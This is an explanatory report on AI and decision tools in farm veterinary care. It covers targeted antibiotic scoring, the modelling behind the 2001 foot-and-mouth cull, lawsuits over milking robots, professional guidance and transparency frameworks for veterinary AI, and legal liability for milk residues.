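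A simple temperature cutoff can select animals for treatment without machine learning. *Infrared thermography or rectal temperature as qualification for targeted metaphylaxis* compared four groups in a trial of 240 steers: no antibiotic, antibiotic for all, antibiotic only for steers with a rectal temperature of at least 39.7°C, and antibiotic only for steers with an eye temperature of at least 39.7°C on an infrared camera. Each temperature rule selected about 49% of the steers, and steers chosen by rectal temperature gained as much weight over 42 days as those in the fully treated group. But very few steers fell ill in any group, so the trial could not show whether the rules missed steers that needed the drug. Nickell and colleagues cite an earlier study in which treating only calves with a fever worked less well than treating every calf.

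None of these trials compared Whisper with a temperature rule, so they provide no evidence that the learned score is better. Temperature is one of Whisper's four inputs, and the trial did not measure how much the heart and lung sounds add. A fair test would give the antibiotic to the same share of calves in each of three groups, choosing them by Whisper in the first, by temperature in the second and at random in the third.

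### Less antibiotic or less disease

Withholding preventive antibiotics means some animals become ill. In *Tulathromycin metaphylaxis increases nasopharyngeal isolation of multidrug resistant Mannheimia haemolytica*, heifers that did not get a preventive antibiotic had about three times the odds of respiratory disease over the next three weeks, though the treated heifers more often carried a lung bacterium resistant to several drugs. Credille, Berghaus and colleagues (2024), in *Antimicrobial Metaphylaxis and its Impact on Health, Performance, Antimicrobial Resistance*, also found that treating calves on arrival improved their health. But they found no sign that the treatment alone selected for resistant bacteria in the upper airway, so how much preventive treatment increases resistance remains in dispute.

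Counting only preventive injections can overstate the reduction in antibiotic use, because calves that fall ill also get antibiotics. At the Nebraska site, the sparing threshold cut preventive injections by 43%. But when the first, second and third treatments for illness were included, calves received about 145 courses per 100 animals, only 11% fewer than the 163 when every calf got the preventive drug. At the first Texas site, where illness was less common, including these treatments lowered the reduction only from 27% to 22%.

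Giving preventive antibiotics to fewer animals does not always reduce total use. Neither temperature rule significantly reduced the total weight of antibiotic used, and *Effects of metaphylaxis on production responses and total antimicrobial use* reports about 6 g per calf with or without preventive treatment in a group with a high initial rate of illness. Credille and colleagues, however, found that preventive treatment increased total use. Selective treatment therefore reduces antibiotic use most in groups where few animals would have fallen ill anyway, and a trial that reports only preventive doses will not show this.

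### From the trial to ordinary use

Staff in the Whisper trial could not override the score and gave the antibiotic "based solely on the algorithm prediction", so the trial measured what happens when people always follow the tool. On a working feedlot, a manager who doesn't trust a "Do Not Treat" message may inject the calf anyway. If staff did this for half of the calves below the sparing threshold, the average saving would fall from 33% to about 16%. Some overrides might also prevent illness, for instance when a handler notices that a calf looks dull.

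The score may work differently in practice. In the trial, the software used each calf's own temperature and weight, and the same two thresholds applied at every site. Nickell (2021), writing for Merck in *Evolution of BRD metaphylaxis to optimize cost and judicious use practices*, recommends entering temperature and weight for the whole group instead, and says that users can change the threshold for each group. The trial did not test this version. If every calf has the same temperature and weight in the software, only the heart and lung sounds can distinguish one calf from another.

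Trained staff who did not know which group each calf was in also checked the animals every day, so an untreated calf that fell ill had a good chance of prompt treatment. Ordinary farms may follow up less reliably, as the Kentucky dairy farmers did with their alerts. A trial of ordinary use would randomly assign whole feedlots to have the tool or not, let staff overrule it, and record each override and what happened to the animal.

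## Recorded cases of harm and disputed decisions

Outside trials there is usually no comparison group, so when animals die after someone acts on a tool's advice, people can argue for years about whether the advice was wrong. This happened after the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, in which the government had used mathematical models of how the virus spread between farms. People disputed whether the models' assumptions were realistic, whether vets on the spot could overrule the advice, and who was responsible for the result. The same questions arise with AI tools, although these models were not AI and were used to advise a government rather than a farmer or vet.

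### The epidemic and the culls

Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs that causes blisters on the feet and mouth. It rarely kills adult animals, but it can be painful, and countries that have it lose export markets. Infected sheep often show no signs, as Anderson explains in the official inquiry report *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002). According to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), the virus had reached at least 57 farms by the time officials confirmed the first case on 20 February 2001. The government's contingency plans assumed no more than ten infected farms at once.

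Vets traditionally control the disease by killing the animals on infected farms and on "dangerous contacts", farms whose animals they believe have been exposed. In late March the government added three wider culls. One killed sheep within 3 km of infected farms in Cumbria and south-west Scotland. Another, slaughter on suspicion, let vets order a cull on possible signs of disease without waiting for laboratory results. The third, the contiguous cull, covered all susceptible animals on farms next to an infected one. Animals on the infected farm were to be killed within 24 hours and those on neighbouring farms within 48 hours.

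Donaldson (2016) writes in *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* that only the contiguous cull came from mathematical modelling. Donaldson ran the Pirbright laboratory, which diagnosed the disease, and sat on the government's scientific advisory group.

Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, counted the farms that lost animals:

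| Reason for the cull | Farms |
|---|---|
| Confirmed infection | 2,026 |
| Suspected infection | 250 |
| Dangerous contacts and neighbouring farms | 5,312 |
| 3 km cull and other local culls | 3,260 |

Officials did not reliably distinguish neighbouring farms from other dangerous contacts, so nobody knows exactly how many farms the contiguous cull affected. The National Audit Office reported that more than four million animals were killed for disease control and more than two million for welfare reasons. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) gives a total of about ten million. About 1.2 million animals died on farms neighbouring confirmed cases, according to *Missed warnings and panic spending*, The Independent's news report on the audit.

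### What the models assumed

Several teams built models during the epidemic. The one that Tildesley and colleagues later adapted has a simple structure:

rate at which farm A infects farm B = infectiousness of A × susceptibility of B × K(distance)

A farm's infectiousness and susceptibility depend on how many cattle and sheep it has. The curve K falls as the distance between the farms grows, and the modellers estimated it from infections that investigators had traced. A computer then simulates the epidemic many times under different culling policies.

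Such a model can favour killing healthy animals because removing them leaves the virus fewer farms to reach. In an invented example, each infected farm infects 1.5 others on average, so the epidemic grows. If culling neighbouring farms prevents a third of those infections, the average falls to 1 and the growth stops. Some of the culled farms will already be infected without showing signs, and others will be healthy. A negative test on a culled farm therefore does not prove that the cull there was useless.

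The model behind the contiguous cull came from Imperial College London. Donaldson says it ignored which species each farm kept, although cattle, sheep and pigs differ greatly in how much virus they give off and how much it takes to infect them. It also assumed that the virus infected a whole herd at once, and that the herd then gave off as much virus as possible until slaughter. Both assumptions about the herd exaggerate the danger from an infected farm, and so the benefit of culling its neighbours.

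The government acted before Imperial's modelling was published and open to wider scrutiny. On 21 March one of Imperial's modellers told the BBC that the epidemic was not under control and would not peak for many weeks. Sir David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, announced the 24/48-hour policy on 23 March. The advisory group first met on 26 March, and culling on neighbouring farms began on 27 or 29 March, depending on the source. Imperial's paper appeared in *Science* on 13 April. According to The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease*, the paper recommended slaughtering sick animals within 24 hours, followed by ring culling over a 1.5 km area.

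Donaldson and Paul Kitching were the group's two foot-and-mouth experts from Pirbright. They supported the 24-hour slaughter target for infected farms, because speed had worked in earlier outbreaks, but strongly opposed automatic culling on neighbouring farms. Donaldson recalls that four teams of modellers dominated the group and that he and Kitching were spectators for long periods. In evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, reproduced in *Wrong, but Useful*, King defended the models, saying they "were learning from the way this outbreak happened" and used details such as its incubation periods. Fitting a model to current data can improve its estimates but does not correct a false assumption about how herds become infectious.

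### How much vets could decide

The contiguous cull replaced a vet's judgement about exposure with a rule about location. The government partly relaxed it from 26 April by allowing exemptions for some cattle and rare breeds. Inspectors could also spare part of a farm if they thought the animals there had not been exposed. Even before then, officials had not carried out the policy in full. Tildesley and colleagues used 2001 data to set the chance that a neighbouring farm would lose its animals in their simulations at 70% to 90%, depending on the region.

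This flexibility did not necessarily direct the cull to the right farms. Large cattle farms were at the highest risk, but the farms culled as dangerous contacts or neighbours tended to be small and to keep sheep. Tildesley and colleagues estimate that poor selection led to culls on another 1,000 to 2,000 farms and prolonged the epidemic by up to a month. Vets' judgement cannot fairly be blamed for all of this, because the exemption for cattle was national policy and the data do not show who made each choice.

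Slaughter on suspicion gave vets more discretion but also put them under pressure. Anderson reports that laboratories had tested about 90% of the suspected sheep cases by mid-May, and only 5% to 10% of those tested were positive. Many people told him they were worried about how many animals killed on suspicion later tested negative. The cull extended to neighbouring farms only after a positive result, whereas the contiguous cull around confirmed cases had no such laboratory check.

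### Did the contiguous cull work?

The critics' main argument is that the epidemic slowed too early for the contiguous cull to have been the cause. *Destructive tension* (Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, 2011) concludes that traditional methods had controlled the spread seven days before the cull began. Donaldson dates the national peak to 21 March at the latest. At a 2002 debate reported by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2002), critics cited the epidemiologist Richard Doll's condition that an effect must follow its cause after a suitable interval. A draft report by a European Parliament committee called it "doubtful" that the policy had curbed the epidemic, according to The Independent's *Cull of 6.5m animals 'may not have affected' spread of foot-and-mouth*.

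If these dates are right, the contiguous cull cannot have caused the peak. It could still have sped up the decline, because the last case came six months later. Tildesley and colleagues tested this by simulating the epidemic with different policies towards neighbouring farms while keeping the other culls at 2001 levels. The table gives the average results.

| Policy towards neighbours | Farms losing animals | Length in days |
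|---|---|---|
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 | 346 |
| Cull the lowest-risk neighbours | 11,405 | 234 |
| Cull neighbours at random | 10,413 | 208 |
| Cull the highest-risk neighbours | 9,287 | 191 |
| Cull all neighbours | 9,223 | 195 |
| What happened in 2001 | 10,598 | 220 |

In the simulations, even a poorly targeted cull spared about 1,700 farms on average, but the results varied widely. In 95% of simulated epidemics without contiguous culling, between 9,499 and 16,188 farms lost their animals, a range that includes the real total of 10,598. The real epidemic was slightly shorter than the range for simulated epidemics without the cull (229 to 529 days). The simulations therefore make a benefit plausible, but they do not rule out that a similar number of farms would have lost their animals without the policy.

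Donaldson also argues that the cull took scarce vets and support staff away from more important work. Tildesley and colleagues simulated faster culling without the contiguous cull. When infected farms were culled within 24 hours and dangerous contacts within 48, an average of 11,894 farms were lost, which closes about half of the gap between the simulation without the cull and the real epidemic. Nobody knows how much faster vets would have worked if they had not had to deal with neighbouring farms.

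The models were better at describing regions than individual farms. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* reports that simulations with one of the 2001 models captured the regional pattern well but identified only about 12% of the farms that reported cases. Chance explains part of the low figure. The model was still a poor guide to whether a particular farmer's animals were infected, though this does not discredit a national policy, which depends on average effects.

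Estimates of how many neighbouring herds had the disease when they were culled also differ. The Independent cites an estimate that 70% of the animals killed in the contiguous cull were disease-free, and describes them as having "died in vain". Tildesley and colleagues cite work suggesting that as few as several per cent of all pre-emptively culled farms were infected. The two figures cover different groups of farms, and neither shows whether the cull worked, because removing healthy herds can also slow an epidemic.

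Tildesley and colleagues defend wide culling partly by arguing that killing too few animals is riskier than killing too many. In their simulations, culling neighbours raised the average loss in Surrey from 30 farms to 32, but cut it in Cumbria from 9,207 to 6,018. Their reasoning resembles the earlier calculation for treating a cow, in which a large benefit justifies acting even when disease is unlikely. The argument is good if the aim is to save as many farms as possible, but their measure counts a small sheep farm and a large dairy farm equally and leaves out the distress of the people involved.

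Both sides included people who had been involved in 2001. Donaldson and Kitching had opposed the policy in the advisory group, and Matt Keeling, one of Tildesley's co-authors, had built the original version of the model that year. That model included the differences between cattle and sheep that Donaldson says Imperial's left out, so its results support the policy but do not show that Imperial's assumptions were sound. Kitching and colleagues' complaint that the government relied on "unvalidated predictive models" still stands, because the later analysis was not available in March 2001.

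### Who answered for the decision

The modellers advised, King announced the policy, and ministers had the power to adopt it. From late March, the government coordinated its response through the Cabinet Office Briefing Room, where the Prime Minister sometimes chaired meetings. Decisions made there committed every department, which sped up action but made it harder to assign responsibility to any one person.

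Anderson found that decisions, including those about extending the cull, had become "haphazard and messy". He declined to blame individuals, and said the agriculture department should begin by admitting that the government had made mistakes. He also criticised the department's habit of deciding by committee and its staff's fear of taking personal risks. He nevertheless thought the culls had helped control the disease. The Royal Society's separate inquiry, which Donaldson quotes, concluded that it was "not satisfactory to rely on the development of models during an outbreak".

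In November 2002 the government accepted nearly all of Anderson's detailed recommendations and repeated that mistakes had been made, according to Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament. The law now requires ministers to have a protocol setting out the criteria and procedures they must follow for pre-emptive culls. They first published one in 2011, according to Business Companion's *Foot-and-mouth disease*. The UK government's *FMD Pre SAGE Minutes* (2025) show officials still considering whether preparations for another outbreak required a separate modelling group.

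### The milking-robot lawsuits

In February 2020, dairy farmers in the United States filed a class action over the Lely Astronaut A4, a robot that was supposed to milk cows and detect udder disease. According to eDairyNews' *Robotic milker failure lawsuit filed against Lely North America, Inc*, the farmers alleged that the robot cleaned teats poorly, often failed to attach to some of them, and used inadequate methods to detect mastitis. They also alleged that drops in vacuum drove contaminated milk against the teats, which could let bacteria in.

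One farmer, Kruger, alleged that he told his dealer the robot was failing to detect mastitis or separate contaminated milk, eDairyNews reports. He said the dealer washed the system and checked the vacuum pump, but the problems continued and he eventually stopped using the robot. The case was settled without a trial.

Nearly 400 farmers claimed that Lely robots sold between 2011 and 2018 harmed cow health, milk production and milk quality, according to Brownfield Ag News' *Lely settles for nearly $122 million in robotic case*. On 1 September 2023, the court gave final approval to a settlement that let them take cash or replace the robot with a newer model. The farmers' lawyers estimated that the settlement was worth $122 million. Top Class Actions reports a cash settlement of $49.75 million and no admission of wrongdoing by Lely. DeLaval had settled a similar case the year before for $55 million.

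Complaints about the robots were serious enough that two large manufacturers paid to end the cases, but the settlements do not establish that bad software made cows ill. The farmers complained about washing, vacuum and attachment as well as detection, and a single payment for all of these can't show how much harm each one did. Stueve Siegel Hanson's *Robotic Milker Litigation* (2023), a statement by the farmers' lawyers, says that nearly all the class members took part. This is weak evidence of widespread harm, because owners had good reason to accept money or a new robot even if their cows were healthy.

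Finding a cow that a detection system missed is also not enough to prove the system defective. Even the well-maintained robots in the Bavarian study missed some cases, so a farmer would need to show that the robot missed more than its maker had promised, or more than a properly working one would. That requires records of regular checks on cows without alerts, which few farms have reason to keep.

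### Why public reports are a poor measure of harm

The robot complaints became public partly because hundreds of farmers had bought the same expensive machine and could share the cost of suing. When a language model gives a farmer a wrong dose, the error may go unnoticed because the cow recovers anyway or dies of what looks like the original disease. If the farmer doesn't save the answer, nobody can later check what the model advised. If the withdrawal period is wrong, the residues may not make anyone visibly ill.

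A lack of reports is therefore reassuring only where people are likely to notice and report harm. In an invented example, bad advice harms animals on 500 farms in a year. If each incident has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming public, there is a 61% chance that none will. If each has a one in 100 chance, the chance that none will is less than 1%.

A single confirmed incident can show that a type of failure is possible and how it happened. Estimating the failure's frequency also requires a count of how often people used the tool. The advice may not have caused the harm that followed it, since the animal might also have died under a vet's usual treatment.

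Companies may know about failures that the public does not. Most of the companies in Brundage's audit disclosed nothing about how their products fail. Complaints that go only to the supplier can help it fix the software, but they don't warn other users or let outsiders count the failures.

A legal duty to report faults would help most if reports also had to include the software version, the information entered, the advice given, what the person did and what happened to the animal. Investigators would also need to know how many times people had used that version, because ten reports from 1,000 uses would be far more worrying than ten from a million. Even then, a product whose users rarely report problems could look safer than it is.

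## Professional rules on a vet's responsibility

A professional regulator can discipline a vet, but it has no power over the company that made an AI tool or the farmer who bought it. Most professional guidance on AI therefore concerns what vets should do. Any recommendations it includes for toolmakers are unenforceable.

### Binding duties and advice in the UK

The Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons (RCVS) keeps the register of UK vets and can strike them off for serious breaches of its Code of Professional Conduct. The Code is binding but does not mention AI. The RCVS's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in practice* explains how vets should apply their existing duties to AI tools.

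| Binding duty in the Code | Advice on AI |
|---|---|
| Provide appropriate and adequate care | Question the output as you would a research paper |
| Stay within your competence | Know enough to enter the right information and judge the answer |
| Delegate only to competent people | Let only people with suitable knowledge and training use the tool |
| Keep clear, accurate and detailed records | Check AI-written notes by hand and correct them at the time |

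If a vet gave a cow the wrong dose because a chatbot suggested it, the question would be whether the care was adequate, as it would be if the vet had misread a textbook. RCVS's *Standards and advice spring 2026 update* (2026) reports that a committee took up the subject in October 2025 and agreed the advice in April 2026. The committee built on the existing Code to avoid "additional, onerous obligations" and was wary of limiting innovation.

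The RCVS considers it inappropriate to "wholly delegate" clinical decisions to an AI tool, and wants a person to take responsibility for every decision. It sets no minimum for how much that person must check. A vet who spent two seconds on each suggestion and accepted them all could claim not to have wholly delegated the decisions, although a disciplinary panel might well disagree.

The advice also lists questions to consider before adopting a tool. They cover the tool's scope and limitations, how the supplier stores data, how the developers trained the tool and whether they can see or edit the practice's data. None covers how often the tool is wrong, though RCVS says the list is incomplete. If neither the vet nor the supplier can answer the questions, the vet should consider whether using the software is compatible with the Code. This puts some indirect pressure on suppliers, but the duty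 is still the vet's alone.

The RCVS's *AI roundtable report 2024* (2024) shows that the college had earlier asked how AI devices used by vets should be regulated. The 2026 advice does not settle that question.

### What the British Veterinary Association wants

The British Veterinary Association (BVA) represents vets and cannot discipline them. In its December 2025 policy position, the BVA agrees with RCVS that vets "are and should remain responsible" for decisions they make with AI, but it also demands that the companies making the AI supply "confidence scores, suitable explainability, and external validation of models". For the confidence scores to be useful, a company would also have to show that they are calibrated.

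BVA has no authority over software firms either, so it wants RCVS and the Veterinary Medicines Directorate, the government agency responsible for animal medicines, to regulate the tools themselves.

BVA's position ranks uses of AI in a risk pyramid. *‘Be positive on AI use’* (Webb, 2026) gives its four levels as minimal, moderate, high and unacceptable. Risk is low when the software has no effect on treatment, and highest when it decides on treatment without a clinician intervening. BVA says the risk rises "exponentially" with autonomy but offers no measurements, so the pyramid is best read as a considered opinion.

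Autonomy is also only one source of risk. A milking robot that diverts suspicious milk acts on its own, and a false alarm wastes some of the farmer's milk. A chatbot that suggests a dose leaves the decision to a person, but a tenfold error could kill the animal if that person misses it. BVA acknowledges that it ranked the uses by their risk to individual animals and vets, and that businesses and governments may see those uses differently. For livestock, the ranking leaves out the risk to people who drink the milk.

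BVA also describes two kinds of human oversight. A human in the loop takes an active part throughout, while a human on the loop supervises and intervenes when necessary. With a human on the loop, the user can see the output before anyone has verified it. Vets are at best on the loop for farm alerts, because the farmer usually reads and acts on them before the vet knows about them.

### How many vets use AI, and under what policies

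In a BVA survey from May 2025, 21% of vets were using AI in clinical practice and 73% were not. The survey also found that 18% intended to use it in future, 40% did not and 42% were unsure. These figures cover the whole profession, so the share among farm vets could be quite different.

An American figure from October 2026 is four times as high. It comes from Digitail's *Veterinary AI Use Reaches 83.7%* (2026), a press release for a study that the company ran with the American Animal Hospital Association, which mainly serves pet practices. Digitail sells AI-based practice software, and its respondents may have been unusually interested in AI. The two figures come from different countries, years and samples, so use has not necessarily quadrupled.

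Even in Britain, many veterinary workplaces have no AI policy. BVA recommended in 2025 that every workplace have one. Vet Times (2026) reports that in a later BVA survey, 46.6% of vets said their workplace had none and around a third did not know, leaving about one in five who could say it had one. If vets are to be held responsible for using a tool properly, it would help them to know what their employer considers proper use.

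BVA responded with an AI toolkit. Zenopa's *BVA Launches AI Toolkit to Tackle Client Self-Diagnosis* (2026) reported the launch on 28 October. The toolkit contains a policy template that practices can adapt, a charter to display in the waiting room, and videos about talking to clients who have already consulted AI. A farm practice could use the template to decide, for example, whether its vets may prescribe based on a farmer's alert list. The charter is less useful to farm vets, who mostly visit their clients.

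### The draft transparency framework

RCVS expects vets to question their AI suppliers, and the Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance is developing a framework for what those suppliers should tell them. RCVS leads the Alliance with Digital Practice, a company that runs a communications platform for vets. According to RCVS's *Transparency Alliance consults the veterinary professions on responsible AI framework*, the draft framework took 18 months and involved vets, developers, insurers and animal owners. The consultation on it closed on 6 July 2026.

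The Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance's *AI Provider Information Framework for Veterinary Practice* (2026) lists 23 kinds of information that the maker of an AI tool should disclose as good practice. How much the maker should disclose depends on which of three risk bands the tool is in. The last three columns of the table count the framework's 23 sections.

| Band | Tools it covers | Full | Lighter | Not required |
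|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Booking, reminders, non-clinical text | 15 | 7 | 1 |
| Moderate | Note-taking and decision-support tools, where a veterinary professional clearly decides | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| High | Tools that influence or produce triage, diagnosis or treatment, or act with some autonomy | 23 | 0 | 0 |

The maker states which band it thinks applies and why, and the practice checks this with a list of questions. Makers have an incentive to choose a lower band because it means less paperwork, and a busy practice may accept their choice.

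The boundary between the moderate and high bands is also unclear. The Alliance gives decision-support tools as an example of the moderate band, but it puts any tool that influences diagnosis in the high band. A program that suggests diagnoses to a vet fits both descriptions. Decision support normally means this kind of program, and BVA describes it as systems that can suggest possible diagnoses or treatments.

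The choice of band changes only the section on peer-reviewed studies and other independent evidence, which must be full for a high-risk tool but can be lighter for a moderate one. The Alliance also expects more detail and stronger safeguards as risk rises, but doesn't say how much. A maker with no independent evidence therefore has the most to gain from calling its diagnostic program "decision support". The Alliance could remove the ambiguity by putting every tool that names a disease or a drug in the high band.

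The disclosures themselves are well chosen. For a diagnostic tool, the Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance wants the maker to report:

- sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values (the negative one is the share of unflagged animals that are healthy)
- how common the disease was in the test, and which species, breeds and ages took part
- what the developers compared the tool with, and whether they tested it on outside data, in real use and on real cases
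- how the tool can fail, including what it omits, and how the company records errors
- whether an update has changed its accuracy.

The maker should also describe the features that discourage automation bias. These include showing uncertainty, adding pauses for review, marking cases outside the tool's scope and stating whether users can accept outputs automatically. Describing a feature does not show that it works, and several such features had mixed results in the experiments discussed earlier. The Alliance could ask for accuracy figures for people using the tool as well as for the tool alone.

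Another section contains questions about who owns the tool and whether the owner sells anything the tool might recommend. For the Whisper score, the answers would show that Merck has an interest in both the score and the antibiotic.

### A lameness camera with no vet present

An invented example shows how the framework would work on a farm. A dairy farmer buys a camera that films cows leaving the milking parlour, scores how they walk and sends a list of those it flags as lame to the farmer's phone. In the maker's test, 10% of the cows were lame. The camera flagged 80% of the lame cows and 10% of the sound ones.

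| 300 cows | 10% lame, as in the test | 30% lame |
|---|---|---|
| Lame cows flagged | 24 of 30 | 72 of 90 |
| Sound cows flagged | 27 of 270 | 21 of 210 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 77% |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | 91% |

If the maker published only the 98%, a farmer with many lame cows would be too confident about the cows the camera did not flag. On that farm, about 9% of the unflagged cows would be lame, compared with 2% in the test. The farmer or vet could work this out because the Alliance also asks how common lameness was in the test. The Alliance asks what the developers compared the tool with too, which is useful given how much gait scorers disagree.

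The advice on cases outside the tool's scope also applies to cameras. When two cows walk past side by side or mud covers the lens, the software should list the affected cows as "not scored". Otherwise the farmer may assume they are sound.

The risk bands fit less well, because the moderate band requires a veterinary professional to make the decision and on this farm none does. The list also determines which cows the farmer examines first, which is a kind of triage, so the high band looks right. The maker could still claim the moderate band by arguing that lameness is a sign rather than a diagnosis. The framework relies on a veterinary practice to check that claim, but no practice was involved when the farmer bought the camera.

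Putting the camera in the high band creates another difficulty. Where an output leads towards a diagnosis, the Alliance wants a qualified clinician to oversee it "rather than a lay person". Under a literal reading, a vet would have to review the list every day, or the farmer would have to stop using a camera to do what farmers already do by eye. A more practical arrangement would be for the vet to agree in advance which cows the farmer should examine and which need a visit. The vet could then check some unflagged cows at routine visits.

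The sections on clients are written for a vet who uses the tool and has to tell the animal's owner. On this farm the owner already knows about the camera, but the vet may not. A vet called to a lame cow would need to ask how the farmer found out she was lame, and whether anyone still watches the other cows walk.

The Alliance acknowledges that farm, horse and pet practice differ, and says later versions may be tailored to each. In its reply to the consultation, BVA (2026) strongly supported the draft and said no part of it was unclear. It also backed a public register of tools, outside audits and a quality mark, and asked for funding independent enough that developers would not appear to "mark their own homework". The certificates under discussion would confirm that a company had disclosed everything, so a tool that performs poorly could still earn one.

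### North America

In the United States and Canada, state and provincial practice acts set the binding rules, and licensing boards enforce them. The boards' association, the American Association of Veterinary State Boards (AAVSB), advises on how these acts apply to AI in *Regulatory Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Medicine* (2025). It compares AI to a scalpel, because practice acts regulate how vets use a scalpel but not the scalpel itself. According to this advice, responsibility for using AI appropriately "rests entirely with the Licensee", meaning the licensed vet or veterinary technician.

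AAVSB tells vets to avoid AI tools without readily available performance data, but also says that makers do not usually report such data. A vet who followed this advice would therefore use very few AI tools. AAVSB also wants written consent from the client each time AI plays a part in a decision. For a camera that scores 300 cows twice a day, that would be possible only if one signature covered the whole herd and every use. AAVSB's definition of a patient does include groups of animals, but its advice on consent seems to be written for single consultations.

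The AAVSB paper lists AI-connected devices for "herd surveillance" as an example of low risk, and X-ray software used without a vet's review as an example of high risk. The lameness camera would therefore be low-risk in North America and probably high-risk under the British draft. The low rating is hard to reconcile with AAVSB's principle that risk rises as human involvement falls, since herd devices often run with no vet involved. The paper also describes how a herd device could fail if it were trained on Tennessee fainting goats, a breed whose muscles seize up when the animals are startled. The device would treat collapsing as normal and might not raise an alert when another herd's goats collapsed from illness.

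The rating makes more sense if AAVSB had in mind devices that only prompt someone to look at an animal. The rating would then depend on how the farm responds. A camera carries little risk when it adds to daily checks, but it could do real harm on a farm that has stopped checking.

The American Veterinary Medical Association (AVMA), which represents vets, is at an earlier stage. Nolen, in *Building a framework for responsible AI in veterinary medicine*, reports that the AVMA set up a Task Force on Emerging Technologies and Innovation to develop a strategy for supporting vets. The task force met in late September 2025 to begin choosing which resources to produce. The AVMA's *Use of technology in veterinary medicine* is a general policy that supports science-based regulation and opposes the obstruction of technologies that do no harm.

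*Embracing Innovation and the Digital Age in Veterinary Medicine*, a March 2024 position statement from Ontario's regulator, the College of Veterinarians of Ontario, says that vets must use their judgement in choosing new tools. It also acknowledges that no government body oversees the technology platforms behind many of these tools. The College's guide to AI-enabled medical devices (2024) holds vets accountable for the care of "an animal or group of animals", so it covers herds.

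### Should the vet answer for the tool?

All these bodies agree that a person must remain responsible, but they disagree about whether others share that responsibility. AAVSB says that errors "fall solely" on vets and their practices. BVA wants "clear accountability from both vets and AI providers" and warns against "misassigned liability", its term for holding people accountable for decisions they did not make. Its remedy is to give the vet or another trained professional the final say.

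The vet's final say is a safeguard only if the vet can tell when the tool is wrong. In the experiments described earlier, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Petra Harms, who runs a veterinary AI consultancy, told an AVMA forum that a human in the loop is not enough and that it must be "an educated, confident human", Nolen reports. John Craig, whose company sells X-ray software, told the same forum that the company's reports carry a "Ready for review" watermark until a vet clears or edits them. This makes it clear who approved a report, but a vet can still clear one that is wrong.

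Critics can fairly object that these rules hold vets responsible for tools they cannot inspect. AAVSB itself describes AI as a "black box" and notes that no established place exists to report errors. In Brundage's audit, most companies disclosed nothing about how they had built or tested their products. Nolen reports that the AI committee of the American College of Veterinary Radiology, on which Craig serves, had not endorsed any X-ray software by late 2025.

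Vets also cannot easily test a tool themselves. Suppose a maker advertises a program as 90% accurate when it is right only 80% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a vet would need about 85 cases with a confirmed diagnosis. At one case a week, that would take more than a year and a half, and the maker might have changed the software by then.

The usual reply is that vets don't have to use these tools. The AAVSB compares using AI with using a drug for a species or disease outside the drug's licence, where the vet accepts the uncertainty and weighs it against the benefit. On this view, a vet who can't find out how well a program works should not use it, and if enough vets refused, makers would have to publish more about how well their programs work. The rule also gives vets a reason to check outputs and farmers someone nearby to complain to.

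This is a good argument when the vet chose the tool and can check its output against the animal. The comparison with drugs is weaker, though, because a licensed drug has passed an official assessment for at least some use. The California Veterinary Medical Association (CVMA, 2024) regards the vet as the authority for decisions, but it also supports applying the federal rules for AI in human medicine to veterinary AI. That would give someone other than the vet a duty to inspect the tools, which could close the gap with drugs.

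Many vets also have less choice than the reply assumes. Nick Jackson, who chairs BVA's AI working group, works as a locum, filling in at different practices. In *The future is here* (2026), he describes arriving to find AI tools already in use. A locum could refuse to use them, but the practice chose them and knows more about how they have performed. The UK government has proposed compulsory licences and inspections for veterinary businesses (Business News Wales, *Reforms to Vet Sector Could Include Cheaper Fees and New Ombudsman*). A regulator with those powers could hold the practice to account for its choice of software.

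Vets may also become less free to refuse AI. AAVSB foresees a "catch-22" in which consulting AI becomes so common that not consulting it counts as substandard care. A vet could then face a complaint for ignoring a tool as well as for trusting it.

A fairer rule would assign responsibility to whoever could have prevented the error. If a program recommends ten times the dose on the data sheet, the vet should catch it. If an update makes a program miss more cases, only the maker can know, and it should be held responsible for failing to warn users. If a practice requires its vets to use a program it never checked, the practice should share the blame.

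The vet may have had no part in choosing or using a farm's AI tool. A vet who has never heard of a farm's lameness camera can't reasonably be held responsible for the cows it misses. But if the vet writes a protocol telling staff to give a drug to every cow on the camera's list, the vet has decided that an alert is sufficient reason to treat, and should be able to justify that decision.

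## Law on products, medicines, food and animal welfare

Suppose a program on a dairy farm wrongly reports that a healthy cow has mastitis and recommends penicillin. It also gives a milk withdrawal period of three days, although the medicine's data sheet gives six. The farmer treats the cow and returns her milk to the tank on the fourth day, and the dairy finds penicillin in the tank. If she gives 15 litres containing 4,000 micrograms of penicillin per litre, her milk alone will bring a 5,000-litre tank to 12 micrograms per litre, about three times the EU limit of 4 micrograms per kilogram.

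Several parties could be liable in this invented case, each on a different ground. In the table, "settled" means that the answer is explicit in a legal text.

| Who | Ground | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Supplying milk before the withdrawal period ended | Settled |
| Dairy | Selling milk with residues above the limit | Settled, if the milk left the dairy |
| Prescribing vet | Poor assessment or wrong instructions | Settled rules, but the outcome depends on the facts |
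| Software maker, if the farmer sues | Breach of contract or negligence | Depends on the contract and national law |
| Software maker, if a consumer falls ill | Defective product | Inference in the EU, unclear in the UK and US |

### The farmer and the dairy

EU Regulation 853/2004 requires farmers to observe the withdrawal period before they supply a treated cow's milk for people to drink. The farmer in the example broke this rule, and bad advice from a program does not change that. The sale would have been a breach even if a fuller tank had diluted the penicillin below the limit.

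Regulation 178/2002, the EU's general food law, makes every food business responsible for the stage it controls, and farms count as food businesses. The dairy must therefore keep the contaminated milk off the market. If it has already sold some, it must withdraw the milk and inform the authorities. Each member state sets its own penalties, so the same mistake could bring the farmer a heavier penalty in one country than in another.

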